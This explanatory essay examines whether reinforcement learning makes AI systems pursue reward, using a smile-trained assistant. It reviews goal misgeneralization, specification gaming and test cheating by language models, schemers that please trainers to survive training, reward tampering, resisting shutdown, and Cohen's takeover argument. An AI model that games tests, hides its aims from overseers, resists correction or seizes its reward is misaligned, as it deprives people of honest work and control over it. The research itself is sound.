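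Turner's essay criticizes the common description of RL as reward maximization. It begins by quoting the textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which describes RL as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that RL is an unpromising way to give an AI good values because it typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal and will tend to wirehead as it becomes more intelligent. Turner calls this passage a prime example of bad reasoning about RL.

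*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, a squirrel acts to maximise the food it eats. Turner also criticised this thesis, at first calling it "just so wrong". When a critic pointed out that reward could be enough to produce intelligent behaviour whether or not any trained agent aims at it, he reread the paper, found it much less objectionable and provisionally withdrew his comment.

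Turner's point about definitions is logically correct. The assistant made of three preferences scores well without estimating reward, and calling its training "reward maximization" does not give it a desire for reward.

The critic, AI researcher Richard Ngo, admitted to having once made the mistake himself, but replied that fewer people were making it than Turner supposed, including in the RL field. He suggested distinguishing the target of the RL algorithm from the target of the policy. The algorithm adjusts parameters to increase reward, so reward is its target. The policy's target is whatever its choices favour. Similarly, biologists can say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness without believing that people do. Ngo predicted that RL researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the two targets separately.

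Some researchers had made the point before. The engineer K. Eric Drexler wrote in 2019 that rewards are signals that guide training, not sources of value to the agents. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on systems whose goals differ from the objective used to train them, already contained Turner's main idea, two of its authors told him.

But some people did hold the view Turner attacked. One reader objected that RL agents optimize reward by definition. Turner also reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio told an alignment workshop that RL trains reward maximizers, and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that Bengio was describing what training optimizes, while Turner was describing what the trained policy pursues. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies, though he adds that Bengio later appeared to back down. Nobody in the exchange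 surveyed RL researchers, so the exchange doesn't show how common the mistake was.

Ngo's vocabulary removes most of the disagreement about definitions and leaves a modest claim. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) states that running a policy trained with current RL methods does not necessarily result in a system that acts to maximize the reward function. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open how often training does produce such a system. The essay also points out that the people building RL systems do pursue reward, since their job is to make something that scores highly. If an assistant's habits make it miss some smiles, its builders have a reason to change the training until it collects them.

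Yudkowsky is a less convincing example of the mistake. His 2022 "List of Lethalities", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in its own edition as *AGI Ruin*, explains why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Turner wrote in 2025 that the list argued for doom from reward optimization and apparently assumed that RL would produce such optimization by definition. But in item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training an AI on an exact loss function, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, makes the AI pursue that function in new circumstances. He makes a conditional claim in item 18, that even if an AI did end up wanting a high reward signal, strongly pursuing it would be fatal, because the AI could also get it by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it.

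Turner has a better case against the 19th item. In that item, Yudkowsky argues that current methods, to the extent they work at all, can only align an AI with functions of its sense data and reward, and that nobody knows a function of a webcam's input that would guarantee that the people outside the webcam are safe. Turner replies that nobody knows how to make an AI care about its sense data or reward either. This applies Yudkowsky's own point from the 16th item to reward.

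### Can a reward function represent a goal?

Turner claims that engineers are not specifying a goal when they write a reward function. He gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer may begin by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws off the ground. The trainer doesn't want a dog with its paws slightly raised, but the treats are a good way to get it standing. Turner calls reward a chisel, meaning that engineers should choose rewards for the thinking they produce in the agent, not for how well they describe a desirable world.

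He also asks what it would mean for a loss function to be "aligned" with writing good novels. It might mean that an AI can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, or that training a certain model on that function produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. A function could meet either condition without meeting the other.

Turner is right that rewards do not have to describe what people want, but they often do, at least roughly. For example, a company that rewards smiles because it wants contented customers has expressed something about its aims. Turner grants that making a training signal reflect human wishes more closely may be the best way to train an AI, and denies only that this follows from what a training signal is. He has also softened the essay's conclusion, which originally said that reward is "not an optimization target at all". The version on his own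 website says that reward does not automatically describe the values of the trained AI.

### Rewarding an agent when it makes you smile

No definition can settle Turner's forecast about real systems, so it needs a different kind of support. On 11 August 2022 he asked other alignment researchers to apply their views to a simple case. In it, a huge neural network, already pretrained on several kinds of data, controls a body in the real world and in simulations. You watch through a webcam that the network doesn't know about at first, and you press the reward button whenever its activities make you smile. Its training gets steadily harder, for example through competition with copies of itself, until it is generally intelligent. Turner asked what would happen next.

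One standard answer was that the agent kills you once it is smart enough and presses the button forever. Turner thought this possible but improbable. Another answer was that the agent paralyses your face into a smile. Turner called this speculative and unsupported, because it requires training to give the agent one powerful desire that also happens to match how humans would describe the situation.

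He expected the agent to have many computations that become active in particular situations and steer it towards things that went along with reward in the past. For example, it might tell a joke when it is near a person. He thought it probably would not value only smiles or only reward. He was also 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that, after thinking its values through, would care only about familiar quantities such as diamonds, happy people or reward. An agent might also care how often it has to look at a cube in a blue room.

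Turner still wrote that something probably does go wrong. He didn't know precisely what, but he suspected he could write plausible stories with endings that were "bad but not horrible". He was puzzled that researchers were designing complicated feedback schemes when they couldn't predict what such a simple one would produce.

Several of them answered that a capable agent's habits would merge into a few simpler or broader goals. Another, who had often told stories like this one, had meant them as examples of what nobody knew how to rule out, not as predictions. Turner's forecast is a weak objection to that use of the scenario, since an agent with many unpredictable values might have a dangerous one. His argument is a stronger objection to the view that rewarding smiles should be expected to lead to frozen faces.

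### Wanting smiles is easier than wanting reward

In Turner's version, the agent does not know at first that anyone is watching and cannot see the smile or the button, so early in training it has little chance to form routines about either. One respondent described a sequence in which something makes a person smile and the person then presses the button. Because the smile is only one step before the press, the respondent thought the agent was about equally unlikely to end up caring about either, and more likely to value something that happens earlier.

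The assistant with the camera is different, because it sees faces from its first day and training tends to make it respond to smiles. If Turner is right that strengthened computations keep steering towards what they are about, some of the assistant's may steer towards smiles. He expects an AI rewarded for putting trash away to end up trying to get trash put away, so an AI rewarded for smiles could likewise end up trying to get smiles.

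His reasons for doubting that an agent will resist its own values may even make the problem worse. An assistant that wanted smiles and understood its training well enough would have the same reason to protect that desire from correction as the trash-collecting AI has to avoid the button.

Part of the objection still holds, because a routine can use smiles without aiming at them. Drivers set off when they see a green light, but they don't try to fill the city with green lights. The assistant may likewise treat a smile as a sign that a joke is working while it aims at something else, or at nothing beyond the next remark, so Turner can fairly deny that smiles must become its goal. But his main reason for doubting that an agent will want reward is that the agent doesn't know about reward when training starts. He can't make that objection about smiles, because the assistant already knows about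 them.

### Is cheating on a test a way of wanting reward?

By 2025, language models trained with RL were often cheating on programming tasks. Many readers took this as proof that the models wanted reward after all, and Turner drafted a post conceding some of his predictions had been wrong. He then decided the concession was a mistake, because the phrase "reward hacking" had come to cover two kinds of behaviour.

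Turner defines reward optimization as an AI trying to increase the numerical reward for its own sake. The AI might overwrite the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number, or search for an input that makes its reward model respond as strongly as possible. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. For example, an AI asked to write a function may write in the correct answer to each test. Turner holds that almost all the cheating people had observed was specification gaming, which his essay had never ruled out.

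Cheating of this kind fits his account of training quite well. If writing in the answers earned reward, training strengthened that routine, and the model now uses it when it sees tests. In an earlier comment, posted under the name TurnTrout, he wrote that such a model optimizes for something like passing the tests. He also rejected a comparison with people who cheat for money, because they already wanted money, whereas the AI doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes writing in the answers to faulty tests, which it treats as a rote pattern of behaviour, from motives directed at reward or at being selected by training.

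Turner does not accept a model's written reasoning as proof that it wants reward either. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AIs think. It may also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. He admits that nobody knows how to test reliably which motive produced an action. This weakens his own side as well, because a model that cheats by hard-coding test answers might be following a habit, trying to pass the tests or trying to get reward, and the cheating alone doesn't show which. He has since published predictions with conditions that would prove him wrong.

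Olli Järviniemi praised Turner's essay in a review, but in a later note beneath the essay he counts cheating on tests by Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking, and thinks various forms of such behaviour are very likely. He considers this consistent with the essay's basic point that the definition of RL doesn't imply that an AI will want reward. Other readers doubted that the distinction between gaming tests and wanting reward matters much in practice, since an AI that games every test and an AI that wants reward would behave alike unless they got a chance to alter the reward itself.

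It is also sometimes hard to tell whether something is part of the mechanism that produces the reward or only something the mechanism measures. One reader mentioned an AI that had to make a program run quickly and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader thought the timer was closer to a camera and proposed asking where in the chain of causes the AI intervenes.

An assistant that changes the smile detector's output from 0 to 1 has tampered with the reward. One that holds up a photograph of a smiling stranger, or paralyses somebody's face into a grin, has changed only the detector's input. Under Turner's distinction, paralysing the face is specification gaming, so his forecast about reward optimization could be correct even if an AI did this.

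## What else could an AI trained on smiles come to want?

Habits, smiles and reward are only some of the motives that smile training could produce. To tell the others apart, we can replace the assistant's smile detector with a trainer who watches each conversation through a camera and presses a button whenever the assistant's companion smiles. When the assistant tells a good joke, the companion cheers up and smiles, the trainer approves and presses the button, and the press makes a computer record a 1. The training procedure uses these records to adjust the assistant.

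As long as the chain holds, an assistant can aim at any link in it and earn about the same reward. An assistant that has only good habits can earn about as much, and so can one that wants something unrelated and does well in training as a way to get it. These assistants behave differently only where the chain breaks.

| Motive | Situation outside training | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
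| A habit of joking near people | The house is empty, but the assistant could telephone somebody | Nothing, because nobody is there to trigger the habit |
| Smiling faces | It obtains a drug that locks faces into a grin | Gives people the drug, however miserable they are |
| People's happiness | A family is enjoying a sad film with straight faces | Leaves them alone |
| The trainer's approval | A cruel joke would make the companion smile but disgust the trainer | Doesn't tell the joke |
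| The button press | The trainer is asleep, and somebody has cut the wire from the button to the computer | Presses the button anyway |
| The recorded number | It gets access to the computer | Types in the 1s and ignores the button |
| An unrelated aim, such as making paperclips | Training is over and nobody can change the assistant any more | Stops pleasing people and makes paperclips |

Some rows cover more than one motive. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) distinguishes an AI that tries to get reinforced from one that tries to do what the training process would reward if it were still running. The second AI has no reason to type in 1s, and it would keep telling jokes even after the company threw the computer away.

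An assistant that wants the button press might do things that have nothing to do with smiles. In *Reward button alignment*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes considers using this motive to get work from an AI. The trainer promises to press the button if the AI does some job, so the AI works hard at it. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough AI would try to seize the button.

An AI could also have a mix of motives. Kokotajlo describes weighted compromises, in which an AI balances several goals in every situation, and if-else compromises, in which it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. With an if-else compromise, an assistant might care about its companions' happiness in conversation and about recorded numbers whenever it works on a computer. No single test from the table would reveal both goals.

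The table doesn't show that the bad motives are more likely than the good one. Kokotajlo points out that many proxies would earn a high reward in training, but so would the goals the developers intended, and asks why the AI wouldn't learn one of those instead. If an assistant might come to want smiles because they accompanied reward, it might come to want happiness for the same reason. To choose between the two, we need evidence about which motives training tends to produce.

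### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence from an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. Throughout training, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned from the pixels on the screen using PPO, over 200 million time steps and 100,000 program-generated levels.

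The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Its designers had chosen the right reward, since they wanted it to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. But in training, going right had always led to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

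An agent that ignores the coin will still reach it by chance fairly often. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small lead may come only from better dodging. The success rate alone would have made the agent look like a mediocre coin collector, even though it may hardly have been trying to collect coins.

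Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. Yet the system's value function, which learns to predict reward, gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to its ratings. So two parts of one system had learned different proxies from the same rewards, and neither proxy was the coin. Even a network that learns only to predict reward may be tracking something that was merely near the reward during training.

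Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at going for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train an agent that went for it wherever it was. Another task needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco's agent kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large region.

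Another of their games is closer to the smile case. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had. An assistant that needs an audience before it can win a smile might similarly come to seek audiences for their own sake.

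Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the rewarded outcome or that occur more often. Smiles are therefore a fairly strong candidate, because they are easy to see in the camera image, while the assistant has to infer happiness. Telling jokes is also a strong candidate, because it comes before the smile and doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

The CoinRun agent is weaker evidence about goals than it first appears. "Go right" is hard to distinguish from a habit, and an agent that runs through a wall and keeps going doesn't seem to be after any particular outcome. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Ngo and colleagues, broadens the notion of a goal to include implicit representations that play the same role as an explicit estimate of reward, so that model-free agents, which learn actions directly, can also count as having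 goals. But we can't tell whether the CoinRun agent had such a representation just by watching where it runs. These agents also began training without knowing what a coin was. A language model has already read about smiles, happiness, trainers and buttons, so CoinRun gives little guidance on which proxy it would pick.

### Do habits merge into goals?

Turner guessed that smile training would produce a range of habits, each active in its own circumstances. Several researchers who answered his August 2022 question doubted that such a range would last. The most detailed reply came from a commenter whom others in the discussion call John, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

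Wentworth argued that training favours policies that can be compressed. A network has a fixed number of parameters. If a policy needs only a few of them, the rest can vary without changing the behaviour, so a compact policy corresponds to many more parameter settings than a larger one, and training is more likely to find it. One general problem-solving procedure and a few simple aims can generate the same behaviour as a long list of habits, with far fewer parameters. Wentworth guessed that human values come from some tens of simple proxies and that machine learning would probably produce fewer. He thought he could therefore "probably rule out" Turner's spread of habits.

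He wrote that other compact proxies might match the reward almost perfectly in training, so nobody knows that the AI would end up pursuing smiles or button presses. If he is right, the AI has a few strong aims, but his argument doesn't establish what they are.

Turner took Wentworth to mean a network that searches through possible plans in every situation and scores them all by one fixed objective, and he gave several reasons to doubt that training would produce one. Constant search is slow and wasteful, and a network that stores the results of earlier thinking can use its limited computation for other things. A single pass through a network cannot loop, so a program that is short in an ordinary programming language may not be easy for a network to implement. (Turner acknowledged that his own example assumed a network with memory, which weakens this point.) Habits that form early might also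 keep search from developing by leaving little for training to improve, though he had low confidence in this. Finally, humans, his one example of general intelligence, do not search in every situation for the best way to achieve a simple objective.

Wentworth replied that the word "search" had misled people. He meant any subroutine that can take a fairly arbitrary goal and work out how to achieve it, perhaps using many shortcuts and stored solutions. People have something like this, because you can give them almost any job and they will figure out how to do it. Turner answered that this was roughly what he already had in mind, apart from some differences over when the subroutines would work for any goal.

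By then the two were much closer than at the start, and their exchange had exposed a gap in the compactness argument. A procedure that accepts any goal can be compact whatever goals the rest of the network feeds into it. Another respondent pointed out that the network could compress its goals as it compresses its plans, by learning one rule that produces a suitable goal for each situation. The assistant might then aim for laughter at a party and working printers in an office, with no single goal behind both. Someone else doubted the premise about parameters and thought the solutions networks tend to learn are more like bundles of assorted heuristics than short programs.

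The argument is weaker still for an assistant with a narrow job. A commenter who broadly agreed with Wentworth expected general search with simple objectives to emerge only from training on a huge range of tasks. The commenter wrote that the habits Turner describes are more likely for an AI trained literally just on smiles, because generality brings it no benefit. Turner's example only partly fits that description, since its curriculum continues until the agent is generally intelligent, which would require training on more than jokes.

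A shorter reply, apparently from Richard Ngo, ties the merging to intelligence instead of parameters. He agreed that less intelligent systems would have the kind of habits Turner described, but expected more intelligent ones to unify those habits into abstractions that correspond to large-scale goals. His essay *Value systematization* defines this process as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers it the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad goals that give it a reason to take over.

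Suppose the assistant jokes at parties, sympathises with the bereaved and fixes printers. As it becomes more capable, it might come to represent all three as ways of making people feel better. But they are also ways of producing smiles, and of getting the trainer to press the button. All three descriptions fit the assistant's past behaviour, but they imply different choices about the drug that locks faces into a grin. Yudkowsky's problem with labels recurs here, because the assistant's old habits do not determine which broader goal replaces them.

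Ngo, who wasn't defending the frozen-faces scenario, asked Turner who would claim that the AI would care about literally making people smile, rather than about some complex goal that humans couldn't understand. Turner replied that he didn't know, that the idea seemed representative of risks he had read about, and that his post was not mainly about who had said what. Turner had little reason to deny that habits can merge, because his forecast already concerned what an agent would value after thinking its values through. But he doubted that the result would be a familiar quantity such as smiles, and Ngo seems to agree.

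### How training selects among motives

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a way to compare all these candidates. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's decisions as the product of many computations, which it calls cognitive patterns. A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. Training strengthens or weakens patterns according to the behaviour they cause, so a motive gains influence to the extent that its behaviour gets it selected. How likely a motive is also depends on a prior, which covers all other influences, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

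The model's main tool is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Mallen and Shlegeris draw one for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. The graph for smile training adds two steps to the chain from joke to recorded number. First, the recorded 1 leads the training procedure to strengthen the patterns behind the joke, which gives them influence over the assistant once it is in use. Second, that influence has later effects, such as more paperclips. We can judge a motive by finding its target on the graph and asking whether pursuing that target would increase the motive's own influence.

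Three kinds of motive do as well as possible on this test. The first is a desire for the button press or the recorded number, which come just before selection and fully determine it. The second is a desire for something else, such as paperclips. It can do equally well because an assistant can make paperclips only if it survives training. A competent one therefore pleases the trainer in the meantime. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an AI a schemer. The third is a kludge, a mixture of habits and narrow motives that together happen to earn the maximum reward.

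An assistant that wants people to be happy gets slightly fewer button presses. In 80 of 100 hypothetical conversations, cheering the companion up produces a smile. In another 10, the companion is contented but won't smile unless the assistant pesters them. In the last 10, the companion is grieving and would rather have quiet, but would smile politely at a joke. An assistant that wants happiness gets 80 presses, while one that wants either smiles or presses can get 100. Training therefore selects against the motive the company intended, but these conversations favor neither wanting smiles nor wanting presses over the other.

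The prior can outweigh that push. Suppose that before smile training the desire to make people happy has 50 times as much influence as the desire for button presses, and that training makes the second desire ten times stronger relative to the first. The desire to make people happy still has five times as much influence. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which a belief depends on both the starting odds and the evidence, and they warn against simply predicting the motive that selection favours most. They think many current models probably finish RL without ever trying some of the cheats that would have increased their reward.

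Other parts of the prior favour different motives. Motives that work everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible unrelated aims than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. One reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which goals networks tend to learn. Speed favours habits, because they skip reasoning about consequences. A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward might lose its original aim through disuse and end up wanting the reward itself.

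Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the AI is able to reach. Suppose the computer copies each recorded number into a log that the training procedure never reads. If an AI wants high numbers in the log and can only get them by making people smile, it will make people smile, and training will strengthen that motive. Once the AI can edit the log directly, it can get high numbers without making anyone smile, and training won't reinforce the motive for those edits because they don't change the numbers it uses.

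Mallen and Shlegeris also raise a possibility that the table of motives doesn't show. When an AI with good intentions loses reward, the update may change what it believes instead of what it wants. An assistant that loses reward for leaving mourners in peace might start to care about smiles, or it might still care about happiness but come to believe that jokes comfort mourners. In the second case, evidence that jokes don't comfort them could still change its behaviour.

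Smile training is well suited to kludges, or mixtures of narrow motives, because it has only one rule for assigning reward. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that a few narrow motives may be enough when developers use only a handful of reward functions, but varied training works against such mixtures because it keeps presenting situations for which the AI has no ready habit. Developers also select for some motives over others when they test a model before releasing it. For instance, they could credibly offer the assistant button presses for insulting its companion. An assistant that wants presses would accept and reveal its motive, while one that wants to remain in use has a reason to refuse.

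The approach assumes that the end result depends mainly on which behaviour is rewarded, and much less on the order in which the AI learned things. An assistant that lost a few presses early on for pulling faces might never pull one again, even if a subtler one would have earned more smiles than any joke. Mallen and Shlegeris find this kind of history-dependence somewhat plausible and say it would make their model much less useful.

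In May 2026, Mallen clarified that the model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of AI motives. Ngo's value systematization is plausibly one such effect. If it is, the graph can help estimate which habits and aims the assistant gets from smile training, but not which broader goal a more capable assistant would form from them.

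## Does the argument hold for AIs that plan?

The assistant made of three preferences is model-free, so it tells jokes without predicting their effects. A model-based agent predicts the outcome of each action it is considering, scores those outcomes and takes the action with the best score. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, illustrates the difference with cheese that has been moved. A person who hears about the move goes straight to the new place, but a mouse has to find the old place empty, probably several times, before it changes its route.

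### A grin that outscores a laugh

Suppose engineers rebuild the smile-trained assistant as a planner. They give it a model of the world, which predicts what the camera will record after each plan, and a smile detector, trained on labelled photographs to score any face between 0 and 1. A search procedure tries out plans in the model, and the assistant carries out the one with the highest expected score. The detector gives a real laugh 0.90, because people who laugh tend to throw their heads back and cover their mouths. It gives a forced grin 0.95, because a forced grin stays still and shows all the teeth.

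If a joke gets a laugh four times in five, and a laugh scores 0.90 and a straight face 0, then telling the joke has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.72. A forced grin scores 0.95, so forcing one would have a higher expected score than the joke even if it failed almost a quarter of the time. If it always worked, it would also outscore a joke that never failed.

Unlike a model-free assistant, the planner need not have stumbled on forced grins during training. It only has to predict the result.

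The planner also needs the detector after training, whereas a model-free assistant does not. Without the detector, the planner could not rank a joke above silence. The planner chooses actions by the detector's score, so the goal reading of the scenario applies by construction, although the goal is strictly "images the detector rates highly" and not "smiles".

The detector's mistakes matter more when an assistant searches through more plans. An assistant that compares five plans may consider only jokes and tidying, but one that compares a billion is likely to find whichever face the detector overrates most. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes this point about search in general, and notes that wiring people's mouths into smiles is a more reliable way to make them look happy than making them happy.

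The assistant's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it adds up the detector's score for every second. Its jokes produce twenty laughs a day of five seconds each, for a daily total of 90. A forced grin scores 0.95 a second, but somebody unplugs the assistant after ten minutes, when its total is 570. An assistant that plans one day ahead will force the grin, while one that plans a week ahead will tell jokes, which score 630. But if it could stop people from unplugging it, a single day of forced grinning would score about 82,000. Yudkowsky described this pattern, in which a machine behaves well when it is weak but causes disaster when it is strong, and in this example it follows from the arithmetic alone.

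A planner like this need not tamper with its own detector. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* recommends a design principle called current-RF optimization, in which the agent judges every predicted future by its current reward function. Suppose the assistant considers replacing its detector with a program that always returns 1. It scores the predicted faces with its present detector, which finds no more smiles than before, so the plan gets no extra credit. That removes the incentive to rewrite the detector, but not the incentive to freeze people's faces into grins, because a forced grin still scores 0.95.

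### How much does Turner's claim cover?

In September 2023 Turner added a note to his essay restricting it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. But in a footnote he says he expects to draw similar conclusions about many model-based systems, and suggests that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation at the time it acts is search. He makes an exception for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans with unlimited computing power, which he agrees would kill its makers and wirehead forever under almost any reward function. He thinks this has no practical relevance because he doubts that any real system trained by RL is on its way to becoming AIXI.

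Gwern thinks the restriction excludes nearly everything of interest and leaves only a narrow, largely obsolete class of agents. His main counterexample is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess. Its neural network estimates how good each position is, and a tree search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. Turner replied that such a system need not be optimizing its reward. The network might have learned to rate positions highly for something that accompanied winning in the past, such as capturing pieces, and the search would then pursue captures.

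Gwern answered that a long enough search reaches the ends of games, where the rules decide who has won, so the network's errors no longer matter. On this view the network is only a cache that saves the search some work. Gwern also pointed out that when programs of this kind are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, which would be strange if their goal were to keep pieces.

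Gwern has the stronger argument about Go. Real programs' play does look like the pursuit of wins, even though the guarantee holds only for unlimited search and they stop long before that. Turner had already granted that reward would be the target if most of the system's power came from searching on the reward itself, so the two disagree mainly about how to describe AlphaZero. The rules of Go determine who won when AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, but the smile planner has no such rule for determining whether the person was happy. Every line of its search ends in the detector's estimate, and searching further brings the assistant closer to whatever the detector scores highly, with nothing to correct the detector.

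AlphaZero's search is also more limited than the assistant's because it covers only moves on a board. No sequence of moves gives access to the computer's memory, so the search never includes faking a win, however skillfully AlphaZero plays.

Gwern's other argument applies even to the methods Turner kept. Suppose a simple network learns by REINFORCE to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. If training stops and the engineers then swap the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one, just as Turner would expect. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and is shown the rewards it has received, and that the engineers swap the levers often during training. When they swap the levers again after training, the network pulls the wrong one perhaps five times and then switches, even though its parameters are no longer being adjusted. A model-free training procedure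 has produced a policy that tracks reward and acts to get it.

This example shows that the training method doesn't determine what the policy pursues. Gwern makes the same point and adds that a model-based method can also learn something that doesn't optimize reward. The example depends on the network seeing its rewards. The assistant with the camera sees smiles, so it could learn to do the same, and smiles would then be something like its goal within a conversation.

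A respondent with a background in the neuroscience of decision-making, apparently Seth Herd, went further, saying that any sufficiently capable RL agent will optimize for reward unless its makers take great care to prevent it. Herd distinguishes agents that act from habit, agents that predict the outcomes of their actions, and agents that first select a future state and then plan how to reach it. People plan when a decision is important, and he expects any capable AI to do so too. *Steering subsystems*, his post developing this distinction, adds that developers may be unable to resist adding such planning machinery to AIs that lack it. It also says this would have an advantage, because aligning the part that steers should be simpler than aligning the whole system.

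Herd is probably right that capable AIs will plan. But a planner can score outcomes by anything, including how much trash is in the trash can or how well a result fits a written instruction. Herd specifies that he means agents that choose the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate that sum fairly accurately. Such agents optimize reward almost by definition. It takes a separate argument to show that a trained planner would score outcomes by reward and not by something that went along with reward.

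### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. They conclude that such an agent has reason to seize control of its own reward. In an interview on Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the reasoning with an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. He stipulates that the box is always right, which sets aside the difficulty of measuring goodness. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

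Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. An agent that believes the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world. The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. Nothing the agent could observe would refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because the computer receives the camera's number.

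The smile-trained assistant could hypothesize that its reward comes either from the smile of the person in the room or from the image in the camera. It could find out which by holding a photograph of a smiling stranger up to the camera while the person frowns.

Cohen gives six assumptions under which an advanced agent runs the test and acts on the result:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
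2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing costs little compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it secure control of its reward, which in Cohen's view means taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including humans, at any contest it is possible to win.

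Testing the proximal hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it unlikely. Suppose the assistant gives it a 1% chance, expects to act for another million steps, and could raise its average reward from 0.7 to 1 if the hypothesis is true. The test takes one step and is worth about 1% of 300,000, or 3,000 units of reward. If the assistant cares only about its next five rewards, the same test is worth 0.015 units and isn't worth running. In a later comment, Cohen draws the same conclusion for an agent that finds the intended reading of its reward quite a bit more plausible. Wireheading is worth trying "just in case", as long as the test takes few steps and the horizon is long.

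After the test, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees for as long as possible. Cohen's interviewer suggested that the agent might just seal the room and show the camera pieces of paper. Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. An agent that adds up reward over a million years has a reason to spend any amount of energy to cut the risk of interruption from one in a million to one in ten million. People want some of that energy for growing food. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen wrote with Yoshua Bengio and others, adds that an agent expecting to gain so much after a takeover might pursue reward before then only to avoid suspicion.

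If the argument is right, an assistant rewarded through a camera ends up with no use for faces, which differs somewhat from the smiley-face scenario. Paralysing people into a grin is a poor way to control the camera's input, since people age and die, and a photograph taped over the lens works better. The scenario's frozen grins fit better with an agent that settled on the distal hypothesis and kept trying to make real people smile.

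People who share Turner's view can accept that a capable agent could work out where its reward comes from. But they reject the premise, built into the first assumption, that the agent is trying to maximize reward and is only unsure what reward is. Turner's trash-collecting AI could learn what the button does and still want only the trash put away.

Cohen answers that this is partly a difference in vocabulary. Where others say that an agent just wants to win at chess, Cohen says it is convinced that reward comes from winning at chess. In those terms, Turner's agent violates the third assumption, because training has given it an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis. Cohen accepts that such agents can exist. A chess program has no reason to consider the complicated idea that it is running on a computer on Earth that somebody could interfere with. But an assistant that already has to understand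 cameras, computers and people can represent that idea with little added complexity.

But an idea can be easy for an agent to represent without the agent acting on it. Most adults understand that drugs act on the brain's reward system, and this doesn't make them wonder whether stimulating that system was what they wanted all along.

Cohen has a better reply for an agent that must keep learning what to do. To do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, for example, an agent has to treat something it can see, such as the score, as evidence about its goal in each game, and it could tamper with whatever it sees. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to. These points make reward-seeking plausible for an agent that still receives reward after deployment and depends on it for guidance. They matter less for an assistant whose training ends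 before deployment.

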